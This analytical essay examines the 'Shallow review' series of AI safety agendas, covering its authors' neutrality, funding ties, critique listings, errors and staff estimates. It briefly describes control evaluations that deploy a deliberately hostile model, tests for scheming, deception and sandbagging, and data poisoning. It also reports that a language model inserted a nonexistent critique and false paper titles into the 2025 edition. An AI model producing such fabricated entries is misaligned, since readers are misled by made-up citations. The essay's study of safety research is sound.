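# Judgment and neutrality in the "Shallow review" series on AI alignment research

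## What the shallow reviews are and what they say about judging

The shallow reviews are a yearly series of long posts that list who is working on what in technical AI safety, the engineering and theory that aim to keep future AI systems from doing large unintended harm. Gavin Leech ("technicalities" on the discussion site LessWrong) and Stag Lynn ("Stag") began the series in 2023, and three editions have come out. Each divides the field into several dozen research agendas and gives most of them a short block of facts and links covering what the work is, who does it, who funds it and who has criticised it. Leech and Lynn called the first edition "mostly just a big index". The authors hope that it will show new researchers their options and show funders what already has money. Both groups would presumably also like to know which work is good, but they have to do some reading to learn how far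 the authors are willing to judge it.

### Three editions and their authors

Leech and Lynn published the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, in late November 2023. The LessWrong post list of the user technicalities credits both of them and dates a companion post of appendices to 27 November. On 29 December 2024, technicalities, Stag and colleagues (2024) posted an updated list, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The colleagues were Stephen McAleese, a user named jordinne, and David Mathers, whom Leech had thanked for comments on the first edition. The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, appeared in mid-December 2025 as a project of Arb Research, Leech's research company. A team divided up its roughly 70 agendas. LessWrong lists it among the posts of Tomáš Gavenčiak, whom the first edition had named as one of the people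 behind an agenda on how language models interact.

Arb Research counts about 800 links in the 2025 edition, against about 300 in 2024 and about 200 in 2023, and explains the rise by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown." In 2023 Leech's only test for including an agenda was that he had heard of it and that at least one person had recently worked on it. For 2025 the team gathered more than 3,000 links with software, had a language model do a cautious first sort, and went through the rest by hand. Because the search became more thorough, the fourfold rise in links over two years is weak evidence about how fast the field grew.

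No fourth edition seems to be out as of 5 December 2026. That probably means little, since the third covered work up to 30 November 2025 and appeared about two weeks later. The team does expect the field to eventually outgrow a list compiled by hand.

Leech wrote the 2023 edition without funding. Under conflicts of interest, he declared that he often worked with ACS, a research group on complex systems of AIs and people, and with PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into the field. He had also worked with Team Shard, a group with its own theory of how values form in trained agents. He also disclosed that the grant programme Lightspeed had given Arb an open-ended grant, and jokingly added that CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, "once bought me a burrito". The edition covers work by ACS, Team Shard and CHAI, and invites readers to donate to Lightspeed, among others.

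Donors on the funding platform Manifund, which Leech had recommended in 2023, supported the second edition, with a top-up from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the third edition and is listed as a funder in many entries. Grading an agenda badly would often have meant criticizing a grant made by the reviews' own backer, and giving no grades spares the authors that awkwardness.

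Several people sign the reviews, and it isn't always clear whose opinions they express. In the 2023 review, "I" is Leech, since the personal remarks open with "When I (Gavin) got into alignment" and the conflicts statement mentions "my org, Arb". The editorial of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* uses "we" for the group and also has an unnamed "I" who does not much trust benchmarks. This is probably Leech, given the years on either side, but the text doesn't confirm it. In 2025 the editorial grew to some 6,000 words and became a separate essay, which Arb Research calls "Gavin's editorial". Lynn's part is harder to identify. Lynn evidently did some of the fact-finding for the 2023 review, because a researcher who disputed a funding figure in the comments mentioned that Lynn had told him where it came from. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 editorial marks any opinion as Lynn's own.

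### What an entry contains

The reviews list research agendas. An agenda is a line of research whose people share methods, aims or leaders. It can span several teams, and one team can pursue several agendas. Some agendas are more coherent than others. *Methodology*, a page accompanying the 2025 edition, gives Anthropic's work on circuits as a very coherent example. At the other end of the range it puts "iterative alignment", the everyday work of adjusting models by optimising their outputs, which the team calls "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious".

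The 2023 review's entry on control evaluations illustrates the format, with all but one of its fields filled in. Control evaluations come from Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. The entry opens with a summary, nominally of one sentence. The evaluators test the people and procedures around a model instead of the model itself. They secretly swap in a model deliberately made hostile and simulate a deployment until a catastrophe happens, the safeguards identify the hostile model with confidence, or the scenario ends without harm.

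The theory of change comes next, and explains how the work would make advanced AI safer if it succeeded. In this entry, the theory is that automatic risk assessment of deployment plans would prevent the worst failures. The entry then names Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Kshitij Sachan. (A reader who asked for more names in another entry was told that being named "isn't meant as an honorific" and is only meant to help readers get oriented.) The staff estimate is "10?", with the question mark in the original. It is given in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one.

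The outputs line lists one big post and another on the way. The critiques line links to criticism of Redwood as an organisation. The funder is Open Philanthropy, and the resources are listed as $5.3 million, which was Redwood's entire budget for the previous year. The same $5.3 million appears under Redwood's work on detecting tampered measurements, so adding up the column counts that money twice.

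Most of these fields hold facts or guesses at facts, but the theory of change requires more interpretation. The authors sometimes quote the researchers' own statement of it. Where they found none, they wrote one themselves, and for iterative alignment they labelled it "imputed".

The second edition added three fields that come closer to assessment. The first names the problems an agenda could help with, from a list of hard alignment problems by the researcher known as Davidad. The second, the "target case", follows Richard Ngo's sorting of research by how hard it assumes alignment to be. In the optimistic case, for instance, a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects what it is doing, while in the worst case models commonly seek power and hide it. The third gives the broad approach, such as engineering or mathematics. All three are the authors' best guesses, and they can be critical.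 For capability evaluations, a category they estimate has more than 100 people, the authors listed the problems it could help with as "none; a barometer for risk".

However, the authors guess which problems an agenda would affect *if it succeeded*, and they have no field for how likely success is. A nearly finished agenda and a nearly hopeless one can therefore have identical guesses about problems.

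### Five criteria without scores

The field left empty in the Redwood entry reads "Trustworthy command, closure, opsec, common good, alignment mindset", followed by a question mark. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, would use these criteria to judge whether an organisation is fit to handle dangerous AI. Roughly, the criteria are that the people in charge deserve trust, the group can keep hazardous findings to itself, it can protect its secrets from thieves, it is committed to everyone's benefit, and its staff treat alignment as a hard problem from the start.

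Leech included the row in many entries, each time with a question mark. He called it "Chekhov's evaluation", presumably after the principle that a gun shown on stage must later be fired, and wrote that he did not score the criteria himself. His aim was "not to throw shade" but to remind readers "that we often know little about each other".

If we take him at his word, the row is a comment on the state of knowledge and doesn't rank anyone. Anthropic gets the same question mark as a lone researcher on a small grant, for whom "trustworthy command" hardly means anything. Still, choosing these criteria and printing them under every agenda suggests that someone ought to be able to fill them in. The second edition removed the row "because we made our point last year and it's clutter", which is a reason of layout and does not reject the criteria.

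### The stated policy on quality and inclusion

Leech and Lynn made no claim to be neutral in 2023. They wrote that "even a linkdump is plenty subjective", because the list assigns each piece of work to one conceptual cluster and someone has to draw the clusters. Leech told readers that they were unlikely to like his clusters. He and Lynn also distinguished the post from the yearly reviews by a writer called Larks, which had helped donors choose between organisations, because directing donations was not their main aim.

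The 2024 statement is shorter: "We don't comment on quality." The authors thought a reader might want a ranking, so in the next sentence they link to one researcher's opinion of the year's best work "for his purposes". In the same editorial, they rename the agenda they had called "prosaic alignment" in 2023 to "iterative alignment". The old name was the established term, but they hold that one should generally name things in ways that the people concerned would endorse.

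A policy of silence on quality gets difficult when reviewers choose what to include, because they have to decide what counts as safety work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* states its rule frankly: "The inclusion criterion is vibes: whether it seems relevant to us." Before applying it, the authors scraped every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and went through the top 100 by votes and novelty.

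A commenter on the 2023 review complained of a "LessWrong bias" and pointed to 16 academic projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded, in partnership with Open Philanthropy, under a programme on safe learning systems. The reply, evidently written by Leech because it includes the phrase "my personal scoping", was that only Sharon Li among those researchers seemed to be doing things relevant to AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at human level or above. That is a judgment of the other researchers' work, if only of its relevance. A year later the Foundation's collaboration with Open Philanthropy had its own entry, with Li as one of the two names listed.

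Omissions, on the other hand, often have mundane causes. Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain circuits behind social instincts, had an entry in 2023 but not when the 2024 edition came out. He commented that the authors could not cover everything, and was told that the 2024 list now had a section on his agenda again, much like the previous year's. Nothing suggests that anyone had come to think less of the agenda. The team wrote in *Methodology* that the omission of a paper or researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance", and Byrnes's case is consistent with that. They also acknowledged that they mostly miss early or hard-to-explain work and end up with "legible work on legible problems", the kind one can already write a paper about.

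The people on the list also have some say over it. From the start, the authors asked readers to report mistakes and promised to edit. For the third edition, they asked 10 friends in the field to read the draft, then asked 50 safety researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best. These checks must have caught errors, but they also meant that many descriptions were read by the people described or their close colleagues. Such checks are more likely to remove a harsh sentence than a wrong number.

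### What judging would cost, and what a long list suggests

The authors call the reviews shallow because they are not specialists in most of what they list and spent only about one hour per entry in 2024 and about two in 2025. Leech wrote of the first edition that nobody had read all the material, "including us", and that the edition probably contained more than ten false claims.

Readers of the 2023 review discussed an alternative, a survey that would openly take a point of view and lay out which assumptions each agenda depends on. The commenter who described it thought it would be valuable but much harder, since its writers would need to understand every agenda deeply. Another commenter had written an opinionated take on someone else's agenda about three times, and said each had taken something like 100 hours, "just to clearly state why I disagreed with it".

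Three cases from one person give only a rough estimate, and a favourable verdict may take less time than a reasoned objection. But the gap is so wide that these caveats hardly matter. At 100 hours each, the 70 or so agendas in the 2025 edition would take 7,000 hours, about three and a half years of full-time work for one person. At two hours each, they take 140 hours. On those numbers, the authors seem to stay silent about quality more because they aren't in a position to judge it than out of tact. It also means that the opinions they do let slip into entries seldom rest on close study done for the review.

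The other argument is that even a list without grades misleads. One commenter said the 2024 review should not be done at all, because its sheer length "fools people into thinking that there's been lots of progress". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* replies in the first paragraph of its editorial that the review was worth doing, but warns that it is "an exercise in quantity", that "activity is not the same as progress", and that readers have to consider for themselves whether the work helps.

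This concedes most of the critic's premise and leaves the reader to deal with the problem. Specialists can probably cope, but the review is also partly for newcomers, who would struggle if forming an informed opinion on one agenda takes anything near 100 hours, and the next edition had more than twice as many links.

The authors partly remedy this by also recording what has stopped. The first edition had a "graveyard" of dead agendas in an appendix. The second edition's graveyard includes the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team and the work on language models by ACS, the group with which Leech often collaborates. These lists show that agendas end, but not whether they end because the idea failed. When a commenter asked whether the whole Superalignment team had gone and not just its name, one of the authors replied that the team was gone but the agenda was alive elsewhere.

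## How the reviews report criticism of each agenda

Leech, Lynn and their colleagues say that they don't comment on quality, but nearly every full entry has a critiques field pointing to people who do. In the 2023 review this field is usually just a row of linked surnames, so readers have to follow the links to learn what the objections are. For ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct every algorithm a model has learned, the field links one summary and seven critiques.

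### How many entries list a critique

In the 2023 review, 53 entries have a critiques line. They divide like this:

| Content of the critiques line | Entries |
|---|---|
| At least one critique by name or link | 31 |
| The researchers' own criticism, in words | 1 |
| "No public critiques yet" | 1 |
| A question mark | 8 |
| Nothing | 12 |

The count leaves out a few headings that never had a critiques line, such as the one for odd model behaviours and a bare heading for several Anthropic teams. An entry goes in the first row if its critiques line points to any text, however loosely related. The entry on causal models of agents is borderline because it has the word "Critiques" with nothing after it, and it is counted as listing none. The authors never explain whether a question mark means something different from a blank.

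Of the 52 entries, 31 (a little under 60%) link some criticism and 21 link none. The figure of 31 is generous, because the entries' own labels show that the criticism in six of them is aimed at something other than the agenda. One links criticism of Redwood as an organisation. The entry for FAR, a lab that studies how AI systems break under attack, labels its criticism "tangential". The only critique in the entry for activation engineering, which steers a model by changing its internal signals while it runs, concerns ROME, a different technique for editing models.

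### What an empty field means

An empty criticism field is poor evidence that an agenda is sound, because sometimes there was nothing to criticise yet. In 2023, for example, two people were working on formal definitions of disempowerment and had no listed outputs, so a rebuttal at that point would have been surprising.

Agendas that are discussed more also attract more critics. Shard theory, Team Shard's agenda, had an estimated four people working on it and five linked critics. David Krueger's academic lab had about 12 people and a question mark in place of critics. This is probably because people on LessWrong enjoyed arguing about shard theory and seldom wrote posts about the lab's papers, rather than because the lab's work was so much less open to objection.

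The later editions give more direct evidence. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* mostly replaces blanks and question marks with "not found" or "none found" (and in one case "zoop"), which at least suggests that someone looked. But two of the agendas marked "none found" had named critics a year earlier. One is QACI, a proposal to have an AI work out its own objective from a fully formal specification. Its 2023 entry lists Hobson and "Anom" as critics. A reader of the 2024 edition reported that the critique by Anomalous, presumably the same person, no longer opened and that its author seemed to have deleted it. That would explain why the 2024 edition omits this critique, but not why it omits Hobson's.

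The other is behavior alignment theory, which uses formal models to predict properties of advanced AI, such as a tendency to seek power. In 2023 its entry linked a critique by Carey and Everitt. The reviewers may have decided that the critique no longer applied, but readers couldn't tell that from "none found".

Other entries gain critiques from one review to the next. Concept-based interpretability looks for high-level ideas inside a model without first working out all its parts. Its entry had an empty criticism field in 2023 and listed four critiques in 2024. Some of the problems they describe presumably existed before anyone wrote about them.

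### From surnames to stated objections

The entries that fill in the criticism field vary a lot in tone. In the 2023 review, the list of critics of OpenAI's Superalignment programme ends with "Gao lol", presumably because Leo Gao worked at OpenAI. Two entries cite researchers' criticism of their own work and label it "self".

FOCAL, a group that studies game theory for AI, submitted an objection to its own work, writing that "our theory of change is not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". This is a serious admission in a review about very capable AI, and readers learn more from it than from most lists of critics' surnames. The 2024 review includes the objection again.

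The 2023 review listed "No public critiques yet" for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. By the next edition, Apollo had published experiments on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says that various people disliked the scheming experiment, "mostly because of others exaggerating it". This wording favors Apollo because it puts most of the blame on people who overstated the result. It also doesn't name any critics, so readers can't check whether some of them had a better objection. The line for the Center for AI Safety, "various people hated SB1047" (a California bill on AI safety), is equally hard to check.

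A year later, some entries state the objection itself. Arb Research reports that the central criticism of tests for whether models deceive people is that the scenarios are "artificial and contrived". It also cites two works arguing that this research reads human traits into models: *the void*, an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, and *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues whose full title compares AI scheming with the quest for ape language.

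The entry on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do, reports critics' argument that a model in these tests may just be playing along with a dramatic story the testers have set up. If the critics are right, the tests measure role-play, and a high score is weak evidence that a model would hide its abilities elsewhere. A newcomer can understand this criticism without opening a link and can then ask whether a given test avoids the problem.

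Most 2025 entries still only list critiques, but they usually give the titles, and a title such as *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* states the objection. The lists have also become more mixed. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the entry on chain of thought monitoring (supervising a model by reading its written reasoning) lists *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* both as a critique and as an output of the agenda. Both listings make sense, since people who want to rely on written reasoning need to know when it is misleading.

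Data poisoning defence tries to keep malicious examples out of training data. One of its two listed critiques is the finding that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size. This suggests that defence is difficult, but it is arguably also a reason to do more work on it. The number of critiques in an entry is therefore not a reliable measure of opposition to the agenda.

### The assumptions imputed to iterative alignment

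The authors' own opinion is clearest in the entry on iterative alignment, called "prosaic alignment" in 2023. This agenda covers methods such as training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The 2023 critiques line opens with the authors' own "hoo boy", then links to two critiques by other people, described as "just the very most recent".

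The same entry has a list of "imputed assumptions". The authors think that anyone who expects these methods to be enough is assuming roughly the following:

- Things are generally smooth, and the dangerous capabilities are harder to get than alignment.
- Training doesn't produce a "mesaoptimiser", a model that itself searches for ways to reach goals of its own.
- Models find it hard to deceive people without practice.
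- Models learn to divide the world into roughly human concepts.
- Models don't contain simulated agents.
- Noise in the data still leaves human preferences among the things a model could learn.
- Alignment is a superficial feature of a model.
- Perhaps, a model's thoughts are partly readable.

The 2024 review added the assumption that training for wanted behaviour will also get rid of unwanted behaviour. The 2025 review put a new assumption first, that language models don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI.

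The 2023 entry names Anthropic, OpenAI and several others, but acknowledges that the reviewers had not seen any of them state the theory. None of them seems to have endorsed it.

Filling in the theory of change was defensible, because the review regards these methods as the labs' actual strategy and a blank would have hidden its most important case. The review labels the list as imputed. It also gives a "steelman", its best case for the approach: developers can see some of the ways a model over-optimises its training signal and correct for them, which might reduce the risk "maybe a lot".

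A long list of assumptions looks unlikely to hold as a whole, and it isn't clear that practitioners need every assumption on this one. A lab that treats human feedback as one safeguard among several could drop most of them. The list also overlaps with what the later reviews call the optimistic case, in which alignment turns out to be fairly easy. Both include the assumptions that there are no (stable) mesaoptimisers, that unpractised deception is hard, and that dangerous capabilities are harder than alignment. The entry is easier to defend if it means only that these methods would suffice if alignment is easy, since people at the labs can accept that without believing that alignment is easy.

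The reviews have gradually dropped the warnings on the list. The 2024 review kept the word "imputed" but removed both the steelman and the remark about not having seen anyone state the theory. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* removed "imputed" as well. It puts the list in quotation marks under the heading "General theory of change", so a new reader would naturally assume that practitioners wrote it.

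Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) also applies the list to a method that it fits badly. Inoculation prompting means asking a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that the misbehaviour doesn't generalise. People who work on this are evidently worried that training has side effects. Yet the website gives the whole list as their theory of change, including the assumption that tuning for what we want will also get models to avoid what we don't want. The site probably copies the text from the broader category to every agenda under it. The 2025 edition names seven researchers for inoculation prompting, so the list is now attached to particular people who may well reject it.

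The authors took more care over the agenda's name. In 2023 Leech wrote that he liked "blind output alignment", a name practitioners would surely have liked less, but he kept the established one. In 2024 the authors changed it to one that practitioners could accept. A footnote in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* also gives accuracy as a reason, since the original post by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was about aligning "prosaic AGI" and didn't call the alignment itself prosaic.

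In the new field for alignment problems, the authors also conceded that the agenda "implicitly questions this framing", so they didn't mark it down for failing to address a list of problems that its practitioners may not accept. The critiques line, however, kept "Hoo boy" for another year and grew from two links to six, one of them labelled "RLHF is the worst possible thing" (RLHF is training on human feedback). The 2025 edition lists eight critiques and drops "Hoo boy".

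### How the team looked for criticism in 2025

The first two editions don't explain how the authors found critiques. The team describes its search for the third in *Methodology*. They looked for LessWrong posts that linked to a piece of work, papers that cited it on Google Scholar, and web pages that linked to it according to Ahrefs, a commercial tool. They also searched by hand and used links they had already collected. They found technical critiques "somewhat rare" and wrote that their coverage of them was "likely severely lacking".

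A commenter on the 2023 review estimated that a reasoned objection takes about 100 hours to write. If that is right, there won't be many. The search methods may also miss some of those that exist. Apart from the search by hand, they mostly start from a known piece of work and look for whatever links to it. This works well for finding direct replies, but it is more likely to miss an argument against an assumption that many agendas share, since its author may not cite any of them.

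The team also generally left out criticism on social networks, "mostly due to scope". They did use a year of Twitter posts to find research, so a tweet could bring a paper into the review, but objections made in tweets were usually left out. This probably makes the agendas look a little less contested than they are. But a tweet seldom has room for a full argument, and including thin criticism also has drawbacks.

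### Three disputes over what counts as a critique

The 2024 entry on guaranteed safe AI shows the difficulty of deciding which criticisms to include. The agenda would let an AI act only when it can supply a proof that the action meets formal safety constraints. The entry listed a comment by Adam Gleave, a safety researcher, who doubted that the ambitious versions were feasible and felt that an earlier paper in this line avoided the hard parts of the problem. A reader called Satron asked the authors to remove the comment, arguing that Gleave had given no reasons for either doubt and that including it would dilute the more thoughtful critiques.

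Satron complained that a criticism in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lacked concrete detail. One author refused to remove the criticism entirely because it came from "someone contributing to the project", but added a footnote with Satron's complaint. Satron was content with that.

The footnote is a sensible compromise, though it shows that a critique could be included because of who made it. Doubts from somebody close to a project are some evidence even without an argument, since that person may know things that outsiders don't. But a reader can't do much with them except trust Gleave. The footnote at least warns readers before they click, and few other critiques in the series come with any assessment.

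The second complaint concerned the same agenda. A reader pointed out that the authors had listed a comment by Nate Soares as a critique when it was a summary. Judging by Soares's own description, the reader was right. Soares had called the comment an attempt at "a distillation of a fragment of this plan" and added that he was only trying to restate the idea.

This mistake appeared in both the 2023 and 2024 reviews. The 2023 review lists Soares as the only critic of the Open Agency Architecture, one of the plans covered by the 2024 entry on guaranteed safe AI. He was only explaining the agenda, but anyone counting critics would have counted him as an opponent. The reader had already complained under the 2023 review and pasted the same comment under the 2024 one because the link had come back. The authors didn't answer in the 2024 thread, and it's unclear whether they have removed the link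 since.

The most embarrassing error was in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, in the entry on AE Studio's agenda, "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach". AE Studio is a company that looks for overlooked ideas, especially methods that improve both alignment and capabilities. The one critique listed in the entry, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", didn't exist. Its web address contained the words "example-critique", which looks like a placeholder that nobody replaced. Someone commenting on the company's behalf said that all three listed outputs also had false titles, although the links led to real work.

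The commenter blamed a language model whose output had slipped through review, which is probably right. The team used language models to extract details about papers and for the final formatting, though they write in *Methodology* that they gave the models one simple task at a time and "closely watched and reviewed" the results. They can't have checked this result closely enough, since opening the link would have revealed the critique.

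The authors corrected the entry, apparently without replying to the comment. By February 2026 the agenda's page on the review's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, listed three real titles and no critique, and the main post has the same corrections. The invented title did refer to a real worry, that a method that makes models more capable as well as better aligned may also bring dangerous systems closer. That worry remains even though the critique field is now empty, which is accurate if nobody has published that objection to AE Studio's work.

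The commenter also wondered how many other entries had similar errors, and at least one does. As of July 2026, the entry on synthetic data in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* credits a paper on inoculation prompting to Said Boulite and colleagues, while the entry on inoculation prompting credits the same paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The review also lists Jiaxin Wen as the first author of a paper on unsupervised elicitation in one place and Haotian Jiang in another. Misattributing a real paper is less serious than inventing a critique, but these mistakes had gone uncorrected for seven months.

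## Remarks on crowded and neglected research areas

The reviews seldom say whether a research area has too many people or too few. Newcomers and funders would like to know, since one more researcher probably does less good where there are already many. Leech gave one direct answer about mechanistic interpretability in the 2023 editorial, and a few remarks elsewhere in that edition point to work he thought was neglected. Otherwise, readers have to infer crowding from the staff estimates and the lists of papers, which are both less reliable for this purpose than they seem.

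### The verdict on mechanistic interpretability

Leech wrote, with "low confidence", that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now". He accepted that it is an excellent way into the field, with "lots of pre-chewed projects ready to go". These projects may partly explain the crowding. A newcomer can start on one much sooner than on an open question in theory, so people may gather in interpretability even if they would do more good elsewhere.

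The same edition quotes a more favourable view in a footnote. The blogger Niplav compares interpretability to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people and can usefully absorb very large sums. Niplav thinks interpretability is reasonably tractable and would help in many scenarios, with "basically unlimited scaling and only slowly diminishing returns". Niplav therefore thinks other approaches to alignment should have to show that they beat it, much as a new charitable cause should have to beat giving out cash.

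Leech and Niplav could both be right. If returns diminish slowly, the eightieth interpretability researcher adds nearly as much as the fortieth, but may still add less than the third person on a better agenda. The key question is how many agendas pass Niplav's test, and Leech doesn't name any. Niplav was also writing about interpretability in general, while Leech was writing only about mechanistic interpretability.

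Readers of the 2023 review hardly discussed the remark. The closest thing to a reply came from someone who had trained under Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. The review had said of reverse engineering, a central part of mechanistic interpretability, that it was "unclear if this is being pushed much anymore". The commenter replied that about three quarters of the work by Nanda's trainees was reverse engineering of some component of a language model, and that plenty remained to be done. Leech thought that mechanistic interpretability had enough people while being unsure whether much work was still being done on one of its central parts, which is a good reason to take "low confidence" literally.

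*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* drops both opinions. Its editorial doesn't repeat the verdict, and a note about how researchers use interpretability replaces the Niplav footnote. The authors don't say they changed their minds.

By 2025, some of the doubts came from inside the area. *Sparse Coding*, in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, covers attempts to break a model's internal signals into separate, readable concepts, mostly with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. According to the title of one critique it lists, the sparse autoencoder "bubble has popped", but the tool is still promising. Another critique is a report by DeepMind's interpretability team, which had found negative results and was giving this work lower priority. The report is better evidence than Leech's aside because the team had done the work and presumably wanted it to succeed. But it concerns only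 one method, and a team can give up that method and still work on interpretability.

### Work that too few people were doing

The most emphatic complaint about neglect is in the 2023 section on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. Leech called the comments in a discussion thread "extremely good" but protested that "none of the authors are working on this!!" He also pointed readers to "Holtman's neglected result".

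One reader's comment on Holtman's paper suggested why people had neglected it. The reader thought the result sounded exciting, but the paper was 35 pages long and they couldn't find a summary that plainly stated the setting and why the result held. Corrigibility was evidently a little less neglected than Leech had thought, since another reader sent in two pieces of work from 2023 that the review had missed and hoped to finish an updated proposal by the end of the year.

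The 2024 edition omitted both the complaint and the reference to Holtman. By then, the entry on behaviour alignment theory, the only full entry under corrigibility, listed five names and three outputs, including a proposal by John Wentworth and David Lorell for making an AI accept shutdown. The entry still gave an estimated staff of only 1 to 10.

In an appendix to the 2023 review, Leech makes a similar remark about using biology to help with alignment, for instance by enhancing human abilities. He saw many agendas but wasn't sure that anyone except Byrnes and a researcher named Thiergart was actively working on them. He added that it "seems like it would need a billion dollars". If he was right about the cost, one more researcher would make little difference, and it would be bad advice here to tell newcomers to go where few others work.

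The entry on FAR is the only one of these that explains why a gap might last. FAR aims to do safety research that others overlook because it is too big for academics or independent researchers and of little interest to the large AI companies. One example is research that exposes embarrassing problems in the leading models. This account is plausible, but it is also what an organisation in FAR's position would tell donors. Donors seem to have responded. The reviews put FAR's income at about $1.5 million for 2022 and its publicly announced funding for 2023–24 at about $10.3 million, and their staff estimate rose from 10 to 25 in a year.

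### Endorsements of MATS and of funders

Leech was more willing to recommend institutions than agendas. In the 2023 editorial he wrote that MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, "works well (on average, with high variance)". He called its London extension a very good idea and noted that MATS was still short of money after a $185,000 grant. He asked readers who enjoyed the review to consider donating to MATS, Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund or Lightspeed, because "some good work is bottlenecked by money".

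All of these except MATS exist to fund other people's projects. A donor who follows the advice mostly leaves the choice of agenda to specialists, which suits a review that doesn't rank agendas. However, Leech had an interest in some of the recipients. Lightspeed gave Arb a grant, and he disclosed in the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the review that he had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant to support the review itself.

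Recommending MATS also conflicts somewhat with the verdict on interpretability. The 2023 review lists MATS among the funders of ambitious mechanistic interpretability, and the commenter who trained under Nanda did so through MATS. Donations to MATS therefore probably paid for more people to work in an area that Leech thought had enough. He might reply that an easy entry point is valuable because people can change topics later, but he doesn't discuss this. Someone from MATS thanked him for the praise and said the list would help in planning the summer 2024 programme, so the review may have influenced what newcomers worked on.

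### What the staff estimates can show

The 2023 edition suggested using the funding and staff figures as a rough proxy for an agenda's size. The table gives the estimates for six agendas from the 2023 and 2024 editions and from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | about 1,000 | 1,000+ | over 500 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 80? | 100+ | 100–200 |
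| Control | 10? | 9 | 5–50 |
| Causal abstractions | ? | 1–10 | 10–30 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Social-instinct AGI | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |

The row for mechanistic interpretability uses the closest match in each edition: "ambitious" work in 2023, a catch-all category in 2024 and reverse engineering in 2025. Research on causal abstractions checks whether a network carries out a given high-level algorithm.

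The authors probably changed their minds about whom to count in iterative alignment, since it's very unlikely that half the people working on it left in 2025. They say that the new figure holds only "in some sense". In 2024 they also had trouble deciding whom to count in one of OpenAI's safety teams. They gave its size as "80", in quotation marks, and warned that this included many people who worked on preventing bad words and copyright violations. Deciding that such people don't really work on safety is a judgment about the work, though it appears as a note on a headcount.

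People inside an agenda can't always count its staff precisely either. One researcher told Leech that the group studying causal models of agents had "probably 4-8 full-timers", depending on how one counted various PhD students' time, and Leech adopted the range. The funding figures can be even less accurate. The 2023 review credited Victor Levoso, the only person on his agenda, with $86,000 from Lightspeed, but he replied that he had received no grant. A funder looking for neglected researchers might have passed him over because of that mistake.

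The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the imbalance between mechanistic interpretability and behaviour alignment theory has grown or shrunk. In 2023 the ratio was 80 people to 3, or about 27 to one. In 2025 the estimates were 100–200 people and 1–10 people, so the ratio could be anything from 10 to one to 200 to one. The imbalance may have shrunk by more than half or grown sevenfold.

The categories also changed. The 2025 edition has another corrigibility entry with 1–10 people and a separate entry for sparse coding with 50–100. Including these changes the ratio to between 7.5 and 150 to one, but the totals may count some people more than once, because some work on more than one agenda. Leo Gao, for example, is listed under both reverse engineering and sparse coding. Arb Research warns that people and work can appear in several places and that the taxonomy is specific to the year.

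Double counting is clearest in two neighbouring entries, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability". Each has an estimate of 30–60 people and lists the same ten names. These include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom can be spending much time on interpretability. The estimates for all 14 interpretability agendas in the 2025 edition add up to between 384 and 934 people, a range far too wide to help anyone decide where to work.

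Mechanistic interpretability has several times as many people working on it as corrigibility theory, even on the estimates that make the gap smallest. The estimates don't show whether that is too many.

### Counting papers and problems

Causal abstractions look more neglected by paper count than by headcount, although paper counts look more exact. The 2025 edition lists 44 outputs for sparse coding and 3 for causal abstractions, a ratio of about 15 to one. By the staff estimates, sparse coding is at most 10 times as large as causal abstractions and possibly less than twice as large.

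Some of the difference comes from how a few people publish. Nanda is an author of 12 of the sparse coding papers, though the entry doesn't list him among its names. A supervisor with many short projects can add several papers to a list in the year that another group spends on one hard result.

The authors estimate that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, yet the six agendas that appear to belong to it list only 43 outputs in total, one fewer than sparse coding. Most of these people work on training at AI companies, which have commercial reasons not to publish everything they learn.

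The review's website also counts agendas by the problem they might help with. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, where small errors could be disastrous. It links 29 to the risk that a model's goals generalise badly to new situations, and only 6 to the difficulty of keeping an AI corrigible.

Each agenda counts once here, however many people work on it, which probably understates the gap in this case. Staff estimates for four of the six corrigibility agendas total 8–35 people, while sparse coding, just one of the agendas linked to fragile values, has 50–100.

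On the other hand, some relevant work is listed elsewhere. The 2023 and 2024 reviews both remark that scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check, is arguably an approach to corrigibility without the theory. Some counts are also low because of the reviews' scope. The website links no agendas to the problem that a plan for preventing an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand, but the 2024 review had already said this problem was largely outside its scope.

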